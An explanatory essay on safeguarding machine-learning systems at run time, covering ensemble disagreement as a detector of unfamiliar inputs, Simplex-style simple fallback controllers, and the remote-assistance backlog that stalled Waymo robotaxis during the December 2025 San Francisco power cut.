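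Suppose a network estimates a parcel's weight from its length and width, and every parcel in the training data is square. The first layer passes on the length in centimetres, and the second multiplies it by 0.1. Two altered versions of the network give the same estimates for square parcels. In one, the first layer adds 0.2 times the width to the length, and the second multiplies the result by 1/12. In the other, the first layer subtracts 0.2 times the width from the length, and the second multiplies the result by 1/8.

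| Parcel | Original network | Version that adds width | Version that subtracts width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 × 30 cm | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg | 3.0 kg |
| 60 × 12 cm | 6.0 kg | 5.2 kg | 7.2 kg |

The long parcel sets off the alarm. A square box full of lead doesn't, because all three versions still estimate 3 kg.

Quint compared the method with a deep ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10. Some unfamiliar pictures, such as small photographs of other objects, were similar to the training data, while others, such as handwritten digits, were very different. The alarm score combined disagreement between the members with each member's own uncertainty. The last row gives the total time to build each ensemble from scratch, calculated from Quint's figure of 8,010 seconds for one network.

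| | Perturb and Correct | Five separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary pictures | 95.59% | 96.56% |
| AUROC, similar unfamiliar pictures | 91.55% | 91.10% |
| AUROC, very different pictures | 95.09% | 94.63% |
| Time to build | about 8,100 seconds | about 40,000 seconds |

The new method and the separate networks are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and the separate networks are slightly more accurate. Quint estimates that training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds, roughly 50 times as long as the new method. Training the five networks in the detection test takes about five times as long. The new method is no faster in use, since both methods have to run every member on each input.

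Quint also tested networks that predict how simulated robots will move. The familiar data came from skilled control and the unfamiliar data from random actions. The new method was the best detector in nine of 11 simulations. In a separate series of runs, it scored 99.8% on a four-legged robot but only 34.3% on a humanoid one. A score below 50% means the method usually rated the random movements as more familiar than the skilled ones.

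### What agreement can hide

Disagreement is an indirect sign of unfamiliarity. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a 2026 study of networks that replace slow engineering simulations, points out that the method never compares a new input with the training inputs. If the members have learned highly correlated solutions, their disagreement is small even when their shared prediction is wrong. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, is an extreme case. In Zamyatin and colleagues' tests, its members disagreed less about house numbers than the deep ensemble's members did about ordinary pictures.

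Suppose the sorting centre runs two readers on 10,000 parcels and normally uses the first reader's answer, which is wrong for 100 of them.

| | First reader right | First reader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readers agree | 9,600 | 40 missed failures |
| Readers disagree | 300 false alarms | 60 caught failures |

If a clerk handles every parcel on which the readers disagree, the machine sorts 9,640 parcels and gets 40 wrong. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.41%, but the clerk has to sort 360 parcels by hand, five sixths of them needlessly. A more sensitive alarm might catch some of the 40 errors if the readers differed in confidence, but no threshold can catch a parcel on which both are equally sure of the same wrong postcode.

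Suppose 100 unfamiliar parcels also arrive, and both readers misread all of them in the same way. Missed failures rise from 40 to 140, but the number of alarms stays at 360, so a manager who watched only the alarms would not notice the increase.

Disagreement between real models can be a poor signal for when to hand over. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50 on ObjectNet. If a system handed over every photograph on which these copies disagreed, it would hand over about half of them, and at least 47% of the answers it kept would be wrong. Language models from different companies would have the same problem, because they share many wrong answers.

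Developers who have labelled examples of a shift can measure in advance how often two members of an ensemble agree on a wrong answer. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) counts these agreements, and gives a small illustration in which five models classify three pictures, making 30 comparisons between pairs. Both models give the same wrong answer in 12 comparisons and different wrong answers in seven, so disagreement would reveal only seven of the 19 cases in which both are wrong.

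Another option is to compare the input with the training data directly. On ImageNet, Quint found that a detector based on distance from the training examples, measured inside the network, scored 92.6% on very different pictures, compared with 87.9% for the new method. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and reconstruct familiar inputs, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar input. But *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns that a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well too. The paper also treats ensemble disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a complete measure of abnormality.

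### A simple controller in reserve

An alarm is useful only if something better can take over. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (Sha, 2001) questions the common belief that diversity makes software robust, and proposes relying on simplicity instead. In Lui Sha's Simplex arrangement, a complex controller normally runs the system, a monitor checks it, and a simple, well-verified controller takes over when necessary.

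Sha illustrates the idea with a list-sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. A complex program sorts quickly, but nobody can prove that it is always correct. A separate check tests whether its output contains the same items as the original list, in the right order. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, the system uses bubble sort, a slow but simple program, instead. The system therefore always sorts correctly, even if the complex program is full of faults.

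Handing over to bubble sort can make the program much slower. For a million items, bubble sort needs up to about 500 billion comparisons, while a good fast method needs about 20 million. If the complex program fails, the answer could therefore take 25,000 times as long, which is too late for anyone who needs it within a second.

A monitor usually can't tell whether a steering or braking command is correct, but it can check whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. Take a car heading for a wall at 20 metres per second, with a fallback that can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

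v²/(2a) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback while the wall is still at least 42 metres away. The recovery region is the set of states from which the fallback can recover. For more complex systems, engineers look for a quantity that never increases while the simple controller is running, much as friction reduces the energy of a swinging pendulum. If all states below some value of this quantity are safe, a system that starts in one of them will stay safe under that controller.

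This monitor doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar input to reject a dangerous command, and it would reject the command even if ten networks agreed on it. However, the recovery region depends on assumptions, such as how hard the car can brake. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 67 metres to stop, so a monitor set for a dry road will switch to the fallback too late. A false sensor reading can also cause errors in both the monitor and the fallback.

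Designers can make the region smaller to allow for such errors, but the monitor will then interrupt the complex controller more often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between precision and computing time. A fixed region with a simple shape is quick to check but leaves out many states from which the fallback could recover. Calculating the region while the system runs can be more precise, but it takes more computing when time is short.

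### Why the fallback should be simpler

A fallback that differs from the main controller but is equally complex may avoid failing on the same inputs, but it is just as hard to verify. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's paper, gives his model of this choice. The probability that a program works without failure for a time t is

R = e^(−kCt/E),

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. Take kt = 1, a complex program with C = 1, a program a tenth as complex, and a total effort of 10. The table assumes that failures are independent and that any check between programs is perfect.

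| Use of the same total effort | Chance of working |
|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% |
| Three complex programs and a vote | 83.3% |
| Two complex programs and a check | 96.7% |
| One complex program, one simple program and a check | 99.6% |

The vote does worse than the single program because each of the three voting programs gets only a third of the effort. Replacing one of the two complex programs with a simple one cuts the failure rate from 3.3% to 0.4%. The results in the last two rows depend heavily on the perfect check, and Foo notes that Sha considered both assumptions hard to meet in practice.

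Sha's main example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The fallback doesn't need to do everything the main controller does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference in abilities as fundamental to Simplex when the main controller is a trained model. For example, a delivery robot's fallback could stop the robot without being able to navigate to the customer. But every unnecessary switch would then prevent a delivery, so false alarms do more harm when the fallback has few abilities.

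### When every vehicle asks for help at once

A person can handle many inputs that a simple controller cannot, but only a limited number at a time. When the UK's flight-plan system failed in 2023, for example, staff could enter plans by hand, but at less than a tenth of the usual rate.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some of the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

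Waymo (2026) said in a filing to its California regulator that the first signals failed at about noon and that its vehicles had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual level, and at about 5:55 pm the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 vehicles operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. Some of the stops had causes other than the backlog, such as ordinary traffic.

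A city hearing in March revealed more consequences. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires. It counts over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 vehicles were in the area. Waymo's phone line for emergency crews was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

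Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and emphasises the danger of vehicles losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo blames the backlog instead. On either account, the power cut made remote help harder to get just when the vehicles needed it.

### How a queue builds up

Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles that each ask for help once an hour on average, and staff who can answer 1,500 requests an hour. If the vehicles ask independently, the hourly total typically varies by about 32 around its average of 1,000, so the spare capacity looks ample. Then a power cut makes every vehicle ask ten times an hour. Staff receive 10,000 requests in the first hour and answer 1,500, which leaves 8,500 unanswered. Even if demand then returned to normal, staff could clear only 500 of these an hour, so the backlog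 would take 17 hours to clear.

That calculation assumes that vehicles keep driving and sending requests while they wait for an answer. If each one stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't exceed 1,000, but most of the fleet is stopped at any time. Moving vehicles send ten requests an hour each, so 150 of them are enough to occupy all the staff. The other 850 wait an average of 850/1,500 of an hour, or 34 minutes.

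| Situation | Vehicles moving | Vehicles waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten requests an hour, normal staff | 150 | 850 | 34 minutes |
| Ten requests an hour, twice the staff | 300 | 700 | 14 minutes |
| Two requests an hour, normal staff | 750 | 250 | 10 minutes |

In this example, asking less often helps more than doubling the staff. After the power cut, Waymo made a change of this kind by adding a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now also triggers an internal alert. Waymo had adopted the confirmation rule early on, when its fleet was smaller, and the rule had worked in smaller power cuts.

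Real queues can be worse than the example, because stopped vehicles get in each other's way. According to an analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of technology and law, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. Remote assistance that treats each vehicle separately is badly suited to such queues.

### Stopping or continuing

The decision to stop depends first on whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without doing harm. A parcel can sit on a shelf until a clerk handles it, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be able to fly it until it lands.

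A stopped taxi falls between these cases because the harm grows with the wait. Suppose crossing at a dark traffic signal without confirmation carries a one in 100,000 chance of a crash that costs £1 million, so the expected cost is £10. If confirmation removes that risk and blocking the road costs £1 a minute, it is worth waiting up to ten minutes. A taxi that normally gets an answer within a minute should ask. If the wait for an answer is 34 minutes, it should cross carefully without confirmation or leave the road, unless the power cut has also made crossing much more dangerous.

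The harm from blocking the road also depends on how many vehicles stop, since one stopped taxi delays a few cars but hundreds can block a fire engine. Waymo eventually told its vehicles to pull over and park, which is much safer than stopping at a junction, but a vehicle can do this only while the road to a parking space is clear.
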